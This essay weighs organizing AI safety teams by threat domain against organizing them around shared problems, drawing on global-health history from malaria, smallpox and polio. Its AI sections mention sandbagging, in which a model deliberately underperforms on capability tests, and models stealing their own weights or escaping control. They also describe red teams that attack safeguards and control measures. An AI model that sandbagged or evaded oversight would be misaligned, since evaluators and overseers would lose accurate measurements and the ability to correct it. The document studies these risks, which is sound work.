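# Should AI Safety Be Organized by Threat Domain or Around Shared Core Problems?

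## What it means to organize by threat or by shared problem

AI safety is research and engineering aimed at keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. A language model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, a political campaign might use one to mislead voters, and a capable enough system might do damage that nobody asked it to do. The charitable funders, government institutes and AI companies that pay for work against these harms each have a fixed number of researchers and must decide what each team should work on.

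AI safety researchers are scarce enough that how they are organized matters. The UK government's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. The page gives seven examples of the institute's research areas, and an even split would put about fourteen people on each. The institute also has a team working on chemical and biological weapons, which are not among the seven.

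An AI safety organization can divide its staff by *threat domain*, a class of harm that it treats as one area of work, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, or manipulation. Each team studies its domain, works out how an AI system could increase the harm, tests for that, and builds protections. A protection for one domain, such as a filter that blocks help with cyberattacks, is a *domain safeguard*. The alternative is to divide the staff by *shared core problem*, an unsolved problem whose solution would reduce harm in several domains. Candidates include making models reliably do what people intend and measuring what they can do.

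Teams for weapons and cyberattack worry mostly about *misuse*, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. In *misalignment*, the system itself pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Both can have a *common cause*, a single factor that produces failures in several places. For example, if a model's training holds up in ordinary conversations but breaks down in unusual ones, the biology, cyber and fraud teams may each patch a symptom while nobody works on the training. Organizing around shared problems is meant to avoid this. The case for threat domains is that virologists know what would help a bioterrorist, and their employer knows whom to ask when the protection fails.

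### The vocabulary of global health

Public health officials have argued over a similar decision since the 1960s. A ministry can run a campaign against one disease, with its own managers and vaccinators, or it can fund clinics that treat whoever comes in. Atun, Bennett and Duran clarified the terms for this choice in *When do vertical (stand-alone) programmes have a place in health systems?* (2008), written for a conference of European health ministers, and those terms apply well to AI safety.

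Atun and colleagues describe a *vertical program* as one that addresses a single health problem through "single-purpose machinery". A specialized service with its own health workers directs and carries out all or most of the program, typically with a separate administration and budget. A *horizontal program* works through the general health services, which are permanent institutions that treat many conditions over the long run. Atun and colleagues also call horizontal programs "integrated", but *integration* is more useful as a term for merging some or all of a vertical program's functions into general services, because a program can be partly integrated. They also discuss *spillovers*, a program's good or bad effects on outcomes it did not target. For example, a polio campaign would have a good spillover if it left behind a better laboratory network and a bad one if it drew nurses away from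 maternity wards.

Their most helpful point is that a program can be vertical in one respect and horizontal in another. They argue that anyone who uses these words should specify whether they mean governance, organization, funding or service delivery. Roughly, governance concerns who sets the aims and who answers for the results. Organization concerns the managers and staff, and whether they work only for this program. Funding concerns where the money comes from and whether it may be spent on anything else. Delivery concerns the people who serve patients and the buildings they work in.

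Tuberculosis clinics in many countries of the former Soviet Union were vertical on all these counts. They had their own management, premises and staff, and budgets that managers could hardly shift. Immunization in many countries is only partly vertical. It has its own unit in the health ministry and its own money, much of it from foreign donors, but the same network of providers delivers vaccines and most other care. In other places, immunization shares its budget, buildings and governance with other services, and the only vertical part is a dedicated team that holds a weekly vaccination clinic.

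Integration can be just as partial. A nurse who offers family-planning advice to mothers when they bring a child for vaccination has integrated two services, and nobody has merged a budget or moved a clinic. Atun and colleagues also pass on a category from an earlier review by Unger and others, the "indirect" program, which general clinics carry out while a separate administration runs it. Donors favor the form because it gets around bureaucratic bottlenecks. So the two words name the ends of a range. Polio eradication sits near the vertical end, routine childhood immunization some way along, a combined protocol for treating sick children further still, and comprehensive primary care at the far end. (Health planners also speak of a *diagonal approach*, in which a program with a specific target builds capacity that serves other targets too.)

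By extension, AI safety work is vertical if it is devoted to one threat domain and horizontal if it addresses a shared core problem. The four elements also fit an AI safety team, but because the team has no patients, delivery has to mean the route by which its work reaches a model or a decision about a model. That route might be the data and training that shape the model, the software that surrounds it in use, or the test results that a company or government reads before release.

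### An institute that does both

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) shows both principles. It separates research on risks from research on solutions, then divides the research on risks into work on specific domains and work on measurement in general.

The institute named six domains. Two are cyber misuse and criminal misuse. Dual-use science covers scientific ability that has both good and dangerous uses, and the institute left the details of that work out of the agenda. Autonomous systems covers AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight, or misuse that escalates out of anyone's control. Human influence covers manipulation, persuasion and deception. Societal resilience, the most loosely defined of the six, covers problems that may arise as AI spreads through an economy, such as unstable markets and people relying on systems they should not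 trust. The institute chose domains that have the potential for severe and widespread harm and that bear on national security, and it expected the list to change.

The cyber work is an example of a vertical program in AI safety, in which one team follows one threat from scenario to remedy. Staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre to identify scenarios in which AI could do serious damage. They define the capabilities a model would need for each scenario and build tests for them. By the time of the agenda, they had more than 80 automated tests. Automated tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, so cyber specialists also probe the model by hand to find out how little human help it needs to finish a task. The same team then studies remedies, for instance by assembling sets of harmful and harmless requests that developers can use to decide what a model should refuse.

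The institute also had research outside the specific domains, which it called "domain agnostic". Its science of evaluations group checks the methods and statistics behind tests run by the institute and other organizations. One of the group's projects is a statistical model that pools information across tasks and AI systems, so that evaluators can draw conclusions from a few expensive test runs. A post-training group works on getting the best performance out of a model, because a test will understate the danger if the model fails it only because it lacks the right tools or prompts.

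The research on solutions has three parts, and none of them belongs to a single domain. In safeguard analysis, researchers attack the protections against misuse, such as refusal training and filters, to find where they break. In control, they consider that a model may be misaligned and study whether monitoring and restrictions would still stop it from doing damage. In alignment, they study how to keep a system from attempting harm in the first place, beginning with honesty. Some of the alignment work is mathematical. Researchers try to prove that if a training process has converged, a certain claim about the resulting system must hold, and then look for experimental reasons to expect convergence.

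The institute intended its teams to work across the divisions. Under the agenda, the autonomous systems researchers work with the cyber team to test whether a model could attack a developer's infrastructure and copy out model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The human influence researchers advise on the social engineering used in cyberattacks. The institute did not publish headcounts with the agenda, so readers can infer little about where the effort went from the count of six domains and five general groups.

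By October 2026 the AI Security Institute's teams had changed, though its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, contains no later agenda. The clearest evidence of the new arrangement is the institute's job board, though it covers only the departments that were hiring. It lists two departments under "Risks", one for chemistry and biology and one called the Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team, and two under "Solutions", an alignment department and a Red Team. Human Influence and Core Technology are listed separately. A separate 2026 advert for a Research Engineer/Research Scientist shows that the institute also has a model transparency team.

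Two of these changes are relevant to how to divide a staff. The agenda had cyber misuse and autonomous systems as separate domains, while the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for the Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team describes a single team that evaluates cyber skills, autonomy and AI's ability to do AI research. The institute probably merged the two domains, although it does not describe a merger in the advert. A merger would make sense because a model that can work through a long network intrusion by itself is showing both kinds of ability, and one set of realistic test networks can measure both.

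The AI Security Institute's Red Team fits neither principle very well. The institute's *Expression of Interest* for the team describes three sub-teams, for alignment, misuse and control, which share methods, tools and findings. The alignment group looks for misalignment in new models, the misuse group attacks safeguards, and the control group attacks the measures meant to contain a model that misbehaves. All three use the same technique of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Method is thus another basis for dividing people, independent of the choice between threats and problems.

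The US also divides some of its AI safety work by threat. NIST, the US standards agency, lists a Chem/Bio team and a Cyber team alongside one called Applied Systems. No list covers everything. In an *Expression of Interest* for work on controls and forensics for future AI agents, the UK's AI Security Institute asked for people whose ideas "do not currently fit under any of the workstreams" in its agenda.

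### How companies arrange their safety policies

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, start their published policies from threat domains. In such a policy, called a *frontier safety framework*, the developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them as they stood in December 2025.

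A company usually starts with a threat model, a plausible path by which an AI system could lead to catastrophe, such as a novice using it to make a known pathogen. The company then derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that path becomes a real danger, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must strengthen its protections, and if the protections fall short, it must hold back deployment or, in some policies, stop development. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. The most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, where the fear is that AI speeds up AI development beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Companies set the thresholds at different levels.

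Judged by the four elements, these frameworks are less vertical than their lists of threats suggest. The threats determine when a company acts, but much of what it then does is the same for all of them. Such a framework resembles the immunization program, which has its own unit in the ministry but shares a network of clinics. Eleven of the twelve policies include measures against the theft of model weights, and a stolen model is dangerous whether the thief wants to make a pathogen or break into computer systems. All twelve provide for some form of accountability and for their own revision. Since the policies may change, these details are best read as a record of late 2025.

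### Three teams on the four elements

The four elements are easier to judge in particular cases, so the table applies them to a team that builds filters against biological misuse, a team that works on alignment, and a toolkit that many teams use to run their tests.

| Element | Biological-misuse filter team | Alignment team | Shared evaluation toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Vertical: answers for biological harm alone | Horizontal: aims at a model's behavior in every domain | Horizontal: serves every team that tests models |
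| Organization | Vertical: its own biologists and managers | A separate specialist team, but for a shared problem | A separate engineering team, but for a shared need |
| Funding | Vertical if a donor earmarks the money for biosecurity | Often earmarked for alignment | Usually the common budget |
| Delivery | Depends on the model | Horizontal: through the training of the whole model | Horizontal: domain teams run their own tests on it |

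The filter team's program looks vertical, but how much the team depends on colleagues varies with the model. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on pretraining data filtering for protein models whose weights anyone can download. The developer removes dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it. The institute found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, in which someone trains the finished model further. A protein model is a tool for biology, so its data pipeline is as specialized as the team. If the same team worked on a general chatbot, its staff and mission would not change, but it would depend more on colleagues because its filter would have to go into a data pipeline that serves every other purpose as well, alongside whatever the cyber team wants removed.

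The toolkit is the simplest of the three. The institute released Inspect, its software framework for testing language models, in April 2024, and has since added tools for running AI agents in sealed-off environments and analyzing their transcripts. The software isn't specific to any threat. A cyber team can use it to test models on network intrusions, and a chemistry team can use it for laboratory questions, while the expertise stays with each team. As with the family-planning advice at the vaccination visit, only one part of the work is integrated.

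The alignment team is harder to classify because "vertical" in health means both a narrow target and separate machinery for reaching it. Health planners seldom need to distinguish the two, since a malaria campaign has both and a village clinic has neither. An alignment team has a broad target but separate machinery. It has its own specialists, and it may have its own money. By February 2026 the Alignment Project, a grant program in which the institute takes part, had raised £27 million in total and chosen its first 60 projects. The team's machinery makes it a vertical program against misalignment, but its target is horizontal because success would change how models behave in every domain.

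In dividing AI safety work, the target matters more than the organizational machinery, and "horizontal" here refers to the target unless the context shows otherwise. The machinery still matters, because even with a broad target, an alignment team with its own budget and journals can lose touch with the people who train and release models as easily as a tuberculosis institute can lose touch with the local general hospital.

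### Is loss of control a threat or a shared problem?

Loss of control is the outcome in which people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down an AI system. It appears to be one more threat domain, since researchers can write scenarios for it and build tests for the abilities it would require. Autonomous systems researchers at the AI Security Institute, for example, built a set of 50 tasks that bear on whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The institute treated it as a neglected domain in an advert of early 2026, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*. It compared the subject directly with cybersecurity and chemical and biological risk, called the risk models for loss of control "far less developed", and announced a new team to write better ones.

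Yet the institute's job board lists the lead role for that workstream under "Solutions", in the alignment department. Companies have not settled this either. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that Google DeepMind has thresholds for both misalignment and misuse, while xAI and the Korean company Naver divide the risks they cover into loss of control and misuse. Meta's policy covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

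Separating a harm from its cause removes some of the confusion. Loss of control is a harm, and misalignment is a property of a system that can lead to it and to other harms. Misalignment can also undermine work in a domain that everyone classes as misuse, such as biology. One way this happens is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. A model that sandbags a biology test has not escaped anyone's control, but it has made the biology team's measurements worthless, and even excellent virologists have no special skill at detecting sandbagging. The institute's agenda warns that sandbagging could delay protections that are already necessary, because evaluators would not know the model had the dangerous ability.

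Loss of control can begin with misuse as well as misalignment, and the institute's agenda included misuse that escalates out of control under that heading. To steal its own weights, a model also needs the hacking skill that a cyber team measures, so an alignment specialist who knew nothing about network security would be a poor judge of whether an escape could succeed.

A serious objection to calling alignment a shared problem is that its usual definition refers to what developers and users intend, and in cases of misuse they intend different things. A model that did what its user wanted would help someone build a bomb. For the model to refuse, as its developer wants, someone must first work out which requests would help build a bomb, and that takes domain knowledge. If the weights are public, a user can also train the refusals away, possibly undoing all of the original developer's alignment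 work. Alignment research might therefore do a lot against loss of control but little against biological weapons, which would make it closer to a vertical program than its practitioners suppose. How far it reaches across domains is an empirical question that the definition cannot settle.

The most workable convention is to count loss of control as a threat domain and alignment as a shared core problem, while leaving open how widely it is shared. The choice affects staffing. If a director lists alignment as a threat alongside cyberattack and manipulation, it will get one team's worth of people, and the director will probably judge them by results on loss-of-control tests, leaving nobody responsible for sandbagging in biology. If alignment appears only as a general problem, nobody has to write down how a loss of control would unfold. The UK institute has people working on both alignment and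 loss-of-control scenarios, but its advert for the new team suggests that it still considered the scenario work underdeveloped in 2026.

### Cross-cutting safety work and general capability

Safety work on shared problems applies across domains, so it is easy to confuse with work that improves AI in general. An engineer who improves a model's reasoning may argue, with some justification, that a smarter model makes fewer mistakes in every domain. By that argument, a lab's ordinary research would count as its biggest safety program on shared problems.

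This argument is too broad. Economic growth improves health across a whole range of diseases, but a health ministry does not count it as primary care. The engineer's case is weaker still, because prosperity does not usually make pathogens more dangerous, whereas a general gain in ability is what makes a model cross the thresholds in the frontier safety frameworks. A model that reasons better about medicine, for example, may also reason better about toxins. Cross-cutting safety work should reduce the expected harm from a model of a *given* ability, or at least help people estimate that harm more accurately. Monitoring an agent's actions and improving the statistics used in evaluations both meet this standard, but making a model faster or smarter does not meet it by itself.

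Some work improves both safety and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's training, is a standard alignment technique and also a large part of what made chatbots worth paying for. The post-training group in the AI Security Institute's agenda is a clearer example. Its members build tools for models, try out different agent designs and train models further. By the time of the agenda, their agent had the best result on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and ranked third among general-purpose agents on a well-known test of software repair. Any company would be glad to have such an agent, but the institute wanted it for testing models, because an evaluation with a weak agent would have led ministers to think a model was safer than it was.

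Elicitation research, which tries to draw out a model's full ability, counts as safety work because of how its results are used, and that use can change after the research ends. If the institute runs the stronger agent inside its own tests and reports what it could do, the work has improved a measurement, but publishing the full method also helps attackers and product teams. A funder comparing spending on threats with spending on shared problems should therefore leave general capability research out of both totals and ask who will have the methods when each elicitation project ends.

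## Disease campaigns and general health services: the main cases

The health debate draws most of its arguments from three eradication campaigns and one policy dispute. The campaigns, against malaria, smallpox and polio, each aimed to end transmission of a disease permanently worldwide. The dispute began in 1978, when governments meeting at Alma-Ata in the Soviet Union set a goal of health for everyone by 2000 through primary care. Walsh and Warren replied in *Selective Primary Health Care* (1980, first published in 1979) that poor countries could not afford this and should begin with a few diseases.

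Doubts about campaigns are older than any of these cases. In his report for 1951, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that many campaigns would have only temporary effects unless permanent health services followed them. Mills quotes the warning in *Mass campaigns versus general health services* (2005), which revisits a 1965 WHO paper by C. L. Gonzalez. Gonzalez thought that countries needed permanent services in the long run but that measures against particular diseases could improve health sooner. He wanted governments to combine the two and eventually retrain campaign staff as general health workers. The malaria campaign that WHO had begun ten years before his paper was supposed to end in much the same way.

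### Malaria, 1955–1969

Mosquitoes spread malaria, and many of them rest on indoor walls. In the 1940s the insecticide DDT made it practical to kill them there. Earlier wall sprays needed an application every week, while DDT needed one or two a year (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, 2011).

Part of the attraction was mathematical. The parasite needs roughly ten days or more inside a mosquito before a bite can pass it on, so only mosquitoes that live that long are dangerous. If 90 percent of mosquitoes survive each day, about 35 percent live ten days. If sprayed walls lower daily survival to 70 percent, fewer than 3 percent do. Halving the number of mosquitoes, say by draining marshes, would only halve the number of dangerous ones. George Macdonald's mathematical model of the 1950s showed the same advantage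 for killing adult mosquitoes and strengthened the case for a global campaign.

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved the campaign in 1955. The plan was to spray every house in a malarious area for four or five years, then stop and spend about three years making sure the disease was gone. In Mills's account of the case-finding, a worker visited each house on a regular cycle and asked about fevers. Anyone with a suspicious fever got an initial treatment and gave a blood sample, which a local laboratory examined. If the sample was positive, a worker returned with a full course of drugs. Once cases were rare, general health workers were to take over the search.

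Spraying cost about $2 a person each year, according to WHO estimates that Walsh and Warren cite. The United States supplied more than 85 percent of WHO's special malaria account until it stopped contributing in 1963.

The campaign permanently eliminated malaria from many regions, though most of them already had well-functioning control programs. Elsewhere the disease came back. Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) had been a model for training malaria specialists, but its surveillance system did not respond to four years of deterioration, and a major epidemic followed in 1968–1969. In 1969 the Assembly conceded that some countries could not eradicate malaria in the short term.

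Many people blame weak general health services. A spraying team needs only a short visit once or twice a year, but after spraying ends, somebody in every village has to notice the first new infections, year after year, and many villages had no clinic to do it. WHO saw the problem by 1962 and started a program, mainly for Africa, to build up health services alongside preparations for spraying, but nobody had a model of the minimum that would be enough. Nepal began handing malaria control to its general services in six districts in 1974 and did so on a large scale only in 1988. WHO's experts had also made the campaign organizations autonomous to spare them bureaucracy, and many lost touch with existing health services.

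WHO's register of countries that eliminated malaria gives this explanation some support. Nájera and colleagues infer from it that, before eliminating malaria, a country may need a long-running control program that leaves behind a rural health service. They also point out that the countries on the register were not highly malarious to begin with, so we cannot tell from the register how much good services contributed and how much milder malaria did.

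Other accounts put more weight on biology and money. Colin Sutherland says in a London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine release, *'Dodgy dossier' partly to blame for failure of war against malaria*, that eradication succeeded only where the parasite was weak and the mosquito vulnerable, particularly where people could afford the best tools. Baird, in *Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history* (2019), stresses that the campaign relied too heavily on DDT and one drug, chloroquine, as resistance to both emerged. Better clinics would have caught the resurgences sooner but could not have made DDT effective again.

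The campaign's structure contributed to the failure, but rigid central planning probably did more damage than the focus on one disease. WHO's planners assumed they already had all the knowledge they needed. They dropped older measures such as draining marshes, and chose new recruits over experienced specialists who wanted to adapt the plan locally. The expert committee advised intensifying the search for cases once their number became "manageable", but campaign managers demanded a more precise criterion. The committee gave them numerical indicators, including fewer than 0.5 cases a year per 1,000 people, which it later tightened to 0.1. It also insisted on local judgment, but the managers soon treated the numbers as thresholds for moving to the next phase.

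The 1970s were a rough test of relying on general health services instead of malaria campaigns. UNICEF and other agencies moved their support from malaria to general health programs, and severe epidemics followed in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey. An economic crisis, more expensive insecticide and unusual weather also contributed. Good general services may well be necessary to keep malaria away, but the services these countries had were not enough.

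### Smallpox, 1967–1980

The World Health Assembly adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959. The program had little money and relied on mass vaccination, and progress was slow. WHO began an intensified program in 1967. Ten years later a hospital cook in Somalia became the last person to catch the disease naturally, and in 1980 the Assembly declared smallpox eradicated. The intensified program cost about $300 million, and the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds of that.

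Mass vaccination continued, but the program came to depend on surveillance and *ring vaccination*. Searchers looked for cases, often showing people a picture of the rash and sometimes offering a reward for reports. When they found a case, a team isolated the patient, traced all close contacts, and vaccinated those contacts and the households around them. The team then watched the contacts and, if one fell ill, started another ring.

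The method worked because smallpox spread slowly. People usually fell ill about two weeks after infection and passed the virus on only after symptoms began, mostly at close range. The vaccine could still protect people who received it within a few days of exposure. A team that arrived quickly could therefore contain an outbreak even in a district where few people were immune.

Smallpox was a good target in other ways too. Nearly everyone who could spread it had a rash that villagers recognized, so if searchers found no visible cases in a district, they could be fairly confident it was free of smallpox. The virus had no animal host from which it could return. The freeze-dried vaccine kept for weeks in tropical heat, and a vaccinator could quickly learn to give it with a forked needle. Malaria had almost none of these advantages. Its fever resembles many others, people can carry the parasite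 without feeling ill, and the campaign had no vaccine.

Advocates of vertical programs cite smallpox eradication more than any other success, and Atun and colleagues note that it is reputed not to have harmed health systems. The program was less separate from those systems than its reputation as a vertical program suggests. According to Nájera and colleagues, the planners had studied the malaria failure and wanted each national program to fit the country's health services and culture. They gave local managers principles and examples of methods instead of directives, and treated continuing research as essential. Field staff investigated outbreaks and clusters of cases before trying to investigate every case.

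The change after 1967 is the best evidence that program design mattered, since the disease stayed the same. However, money and better equipment arrived along with the new method, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Because the comparison is between two campaigns, it also cannot show whether a campaign does better than general services.

### Alma-Ata and the selective reply

The malaria setbacks helped start a movement for primary care, which led to the Alma-Ata conference. Its declaration set the goal that by 2000 everyone would be healthy enough to lead "a socially and economically productive life". It defined primary health care broadly, to include not only immunization, maternal care, essential drugs and treatment for common illnesses, but also safe water, sanitation, nutrition and health education. Supporters reasoned that the diseases of poverty share causes. A child saved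 from measles by a vaccine may die of diarrhea the next year if the water is still dirty.

Walsh and Warren called the goal "above reproach" but unattainable. They cited World Bank estimates that basic health services for all the poor in developing countries would cost $5.4–9.3 billion by 2000, in 1975 prices. These estimates covered buildings and initial training but no salaries or new supplies. Water and sanitation would cost another $135–260 billion.

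Walsh and Warren proposed first ranking infections by how common they were, how much illness and death they caused, and how feasible they were to control. Lassa fever killed 30 to 66 percent of patients in the known outbreaks, but there was no vaccine and nobody knew how it spread. Roundworm infected a billion people but killed very few of them. Malaria ranked far above both because it killed about a million children a year in Africa alone and there were practical ways to control it. The top group also included diarrheal diseases, measles, whooping cough, neonatal tetanus and schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Respiratory infections went into the second group despite their high death toll because Walsh and Warren saw no effective way to control them.

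They then compared different methods by their cost per death prevented, using results from real projects and estimates for a model rural area of Africa with 500,000 people. The table gives their main figures in dollars of the time.

| Intervention | Cost per person per year | Cost per infant or child death averted |
|---|---|---|
| Basic primary health care | $0.40–7.50 (median $2) | $144–20,000 (median $700), infants |
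| Mosquito control for malaria | $2 | $600, infants |
| River blindness control | $0.90 | Few such deaths to avert |
| Community water and sanitation | $30–54 to build | $3,600–4,300 |
| Extra food for children (Narangwal, India) | $1.75 | $213, infants; $3,000, older children |
| Selective primary health care | $0.25 | $200–250 |

The last row is a package that Walsh and Warren put together themselves. It included vaccines for children against measles, diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, tetanus shots for pregnant women, and encouragement of breastfeeding. Young children with fevers would get chloroquine, and families would learn to treat diarrhea with packets of rehydration salts. Either fixed clinics or mobile units could deliver the package, but the cost estimate assumed a mobile unit that visited every four to six months. One such unit in Botswana saw 753 patients on a 490-mile trip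 for $951, or $1.26 each. If the service reached half of the children and mothers, Walsh and Warren expected deaths from measles to fall by at least half and deaths from malaria by a quarter.

At 25 cents per person, the package would cost $125,000 a year in the model area and prevent 500 to 625 deaths of young children. The birth and death rates in the paper imply about 3,400 infant deaths there each year, so most of them would still occur. Walsh and Warren did call the package an interim strategy.

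The comparison is also weaker than it looks in the table. Walsh and Warren acknowledged that nobody had yet tried such a program. They compared a plan, which assumed that the service would reach half of its intended recipients, with the records of real projects. The medical care project at Narangwal had prevented infant deaths for $144 each, less than the estimate for their package, although each death it prevented among children aged one to three cost $988.

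Critics objected that the ranking favored what was easy to count, a complaint Habicht and Berman made in the title of *Planning primary health services from a body count?* Walsh and Warren counted only deaths averted and admitted that they had left out illness, disability and other benefits because these were much harder to measure. By that standard, a program against river blindness achieves almost nothing, since the disease blinds many people but kills few. Counting only deaths also leaves out the hours that women no longer spend carrying water when they get a new water supply.

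Relying on a mobile unit also limited what the package could include. A unit that comes two or three times a year is little help with an obstructed labor or with pneumonia, which can kill a child in days. Penicillin injections at Narangwal had halved deaths among children with pneumonia, but someone has to be there to give them when the child falls ill. Much of a permanent clinic's value is that it can treat whatever problems patients bring in, and a short list of interventions mostly leaves that out.

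The objection is sound, but it does not show that clinics would have saved more lives for the same money. A ministry with 25 cents a head could not have built many clinics. Tollman, Doherty and Mulligan also note in *General Primary Care* that planners intended selective interventions as entry points into the wider health system. In the 1980s UNICEF promoted a similar short list: growth monitoring, oral rehydration, breastfeeding and immunization. Later reformers wanted general services to concentrate on a package of cost-effective treatments. Mills describes this as a middle way that did not resolve the tension between disease campaigns and general services. She found that by 2005 many low-income countries were no nearer to the strong general services Gonzalez had wanted.

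Walsh and Warren's figures are more useful for choosing treatments than for choosing a program structure. Measles vaccination is cost-effective largely because of the disease itself, since one visit can give lasting protection and can be scheduled in advance. The same shot works whether a mobile unit or a clinic gives it.

### Polio since 1988

Polio was only in the second group of Walsh and Warren's ranking because it killed few people, but the campaign against it has become the longest and most expensive of the three. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO, UNICEF and Rotary, began in 1988 and originally aimed to eradicate polio by 2000, according to Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap*. Vaccinators give children drops of oral vaccine in repeated mass campaigns, while surveillance staff look for cases of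 sudden paralysis and for virus in sewage. Donors have contributed over $21 billion, and cases have fallen by 99.9 percent, according to GPEI's *Donors & Financing*. Inflation accounts for only a small part of the difference between this sum and the cost of smallpox eradication.

Pakistan shows how much a vertical program can do where general services are weak. Its polio cases fell from an estimated 20,000 a year in the early 1990s to 31 in 2025 (The Express Tribune, *2 new polio cases confirmed in K-P as total reaches three*, 2026). The last cases have been much harder to prevent. Worldwide, wild polio cases rose from 6 in 2021 to 99 in 2024, then fell to 52 in 2025 (WHO, *Polio Global update*, 2026). Wild polio is still endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In 2026, Afghanistan had 50 cases by early November (Herriman, *Polio*, 2026), and Pakistan had confirmed 11 by December 1 (Herriman,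 *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026).

As of May 2026, the global target was to interrupt endemic transmission in 2026, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The autumn's cases leave almost no chance of that. GPEI (2024) had already postponed its deadlines to the end of 2027 for certifying that wild polio is gone and to the end of 2029 for the main vaccine-derived strain. The 2027 deadline now looks very unlikely to be met as well. GPEI also raised its budget from $4.8 billion for 2022–2026 to $6.9 billion for 2022–2029.

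Much of the difficulty comes from the virus itself. Polio spreads mainly through feces, and only about one infection in 200 causes permanent paralysis. By the time a doctor sees a paralyzed patient, hundreds of other people may have had the virus without knowing it, so ring vaccination around the patient would come too late. In 2025 WHO counted 760 detections of wild virus in sewage and other samples, along with the 52 cases.

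The oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can spread from child to child and, where too few children are immune, regain the ability to paralyze. Health Policy Watch's *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* reported 151 cases of the main vaccine-derived type in 13 countries by late October 2025 and described the problem as persistent where routine immunization is weak. Here polio does support the argument for general services, because routine immunization protects each new group of babies between campaigns, and occasional mass vaccination is an imperfect substitute.

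Politics and trust explain some of the delay in eradicating polio better than biology or program structure. Vaccinators have trouble reaching parts of northwestern Pakistan. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan officials attribute their country's 2026 surge to the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Some of Pakistan's cases, in turn, have genetic links to Afghanistan. In Arab News's *More time and money needed to wipe out polio, global group says*, a polio official says the program has stopped transmission everywhere, but not everywhere at the same time. Adepoju's *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (2026) describes a man in northern Nigeria who suspected that foreigners were using the vaccine to reduce the local population. His family accepted it only after a respected Islamic leader had spent several days talking with them.

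GPEI now has less money for this work. GPEI (2025) planned for a 30 percent budget cut in 2026 and closer integration with immunization services. The UK has since decided to end its direct funding (Levin, *World Polio Day*, 2026). Pakistan plans to vaccinate more than 45 million children from December 12 to 18, in its third national campaign of the year (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026*, 2026). The country has only 11 confirmed cases, but the rise from 6 cases worldwide in 2021 to 99 in 2024 shows how risky it would be to stop early.

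## What comparative studies in health found

None of the three eradication campaigns had a control group, so nobody can say what the same money would have achieved in general clinics. To study that question, some researchers have run trials that compare separate and integrated services. Others have used surveys and national statistics to estimate how a large disease program affects deaths and the rest of a country's health care.

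### Trials of integrated services

Dudley and Garner (2011), in *Strategies for integrating primary health services in low- and middle-income countries*, reviewed the trials for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence by strict common rules. They found only nine studies from three decades of research that met their standards, counting two parts of one Indian project separately. Five were randomized, and the other four measured outcomes before and after a change, both in places that made the change and in similar places that did not.

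Five studies tested an add-on, in which staff kept their existing service and offered one more, such as an HIV test. Four compared fuller integration with separate services, and the Indian project contributed to both groups. The studies were too different to pool, so the table lists their main results separately. Each comparison puts the integrated or add-on arrangement first. The last column gives Dudley and Garner's grade for how far to trust the estimates.

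| Place | Arrangement tested | Use of the service | Health outcome | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo | Add-on: family-planning advice at vaccination visits | New users up by 107 a month, against 23 | Not measured | Low |
| Zambia | Add-on: contraceptives at an HIV testing center | 79% of couples started a method, against 33% | Pregnancy in 19.5%, against 22% | Moderate |
| South Africa | Add-on: HIV tests at tuberculosis clinics | 20% of patients tested, against 6.5% | Not measured | High |
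| South Africa | Add-on: HIV tests at clinics for sexually transmitted infections | 57% tested, against 47% | Not measured | Moderate |
| Tanzania | Routine clinics, against special services for sexually transmitted infections | 41% of referred women attended, against 76% | Not measured | Low |
| Nepal | General services, against a separate family-planning and child health program | Contraceptive use up 3 points, against 2 | Infant deaths per 1,000 births down 25, against 47 | Low |
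| Narangwal, India | Nutrition and child health care together, against each alone | Not compared | 81 infant deaths per 1,000 births, against 97 (nutrition) and 70 (health care) | Very low |
| Zimbabwe | Combined clinic and community HIV program, against ordinary services | No clear change in how soon people sought treatment | 2.0 new HIV infections per 100 people a year, against 1.5; no clear difference after adjustment | High |

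Adding a service raised its use in all four clinic-based add-on studies. In Togo, vaccination clinics gave more doses over the study period whether or not their staff also talked about family planning, so the extra task did not obviously interfere with vaccination. In South Africa, the tuberculosis clinics that offered HIV tests found the virus in 8.5 percent of new patients, compared with 2.5 percent at other clinics. However, when the clinics for sexually transmitted infections switched to offering everyone a test, about 25 percent of the patients who got the offer refused, compared with 17 percent under the old system.

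It is less clear that the add-ons made anyone healthier. The Zambian trial followed couples for a year and found almost no difference in pregnancies, probably because many stopped using their contraceptive or used the pill incorrectly. The trial was also small, with 51 pregnancies in all, so its result is compatible with the add-on either cutting or raising pregnancies by almost half.

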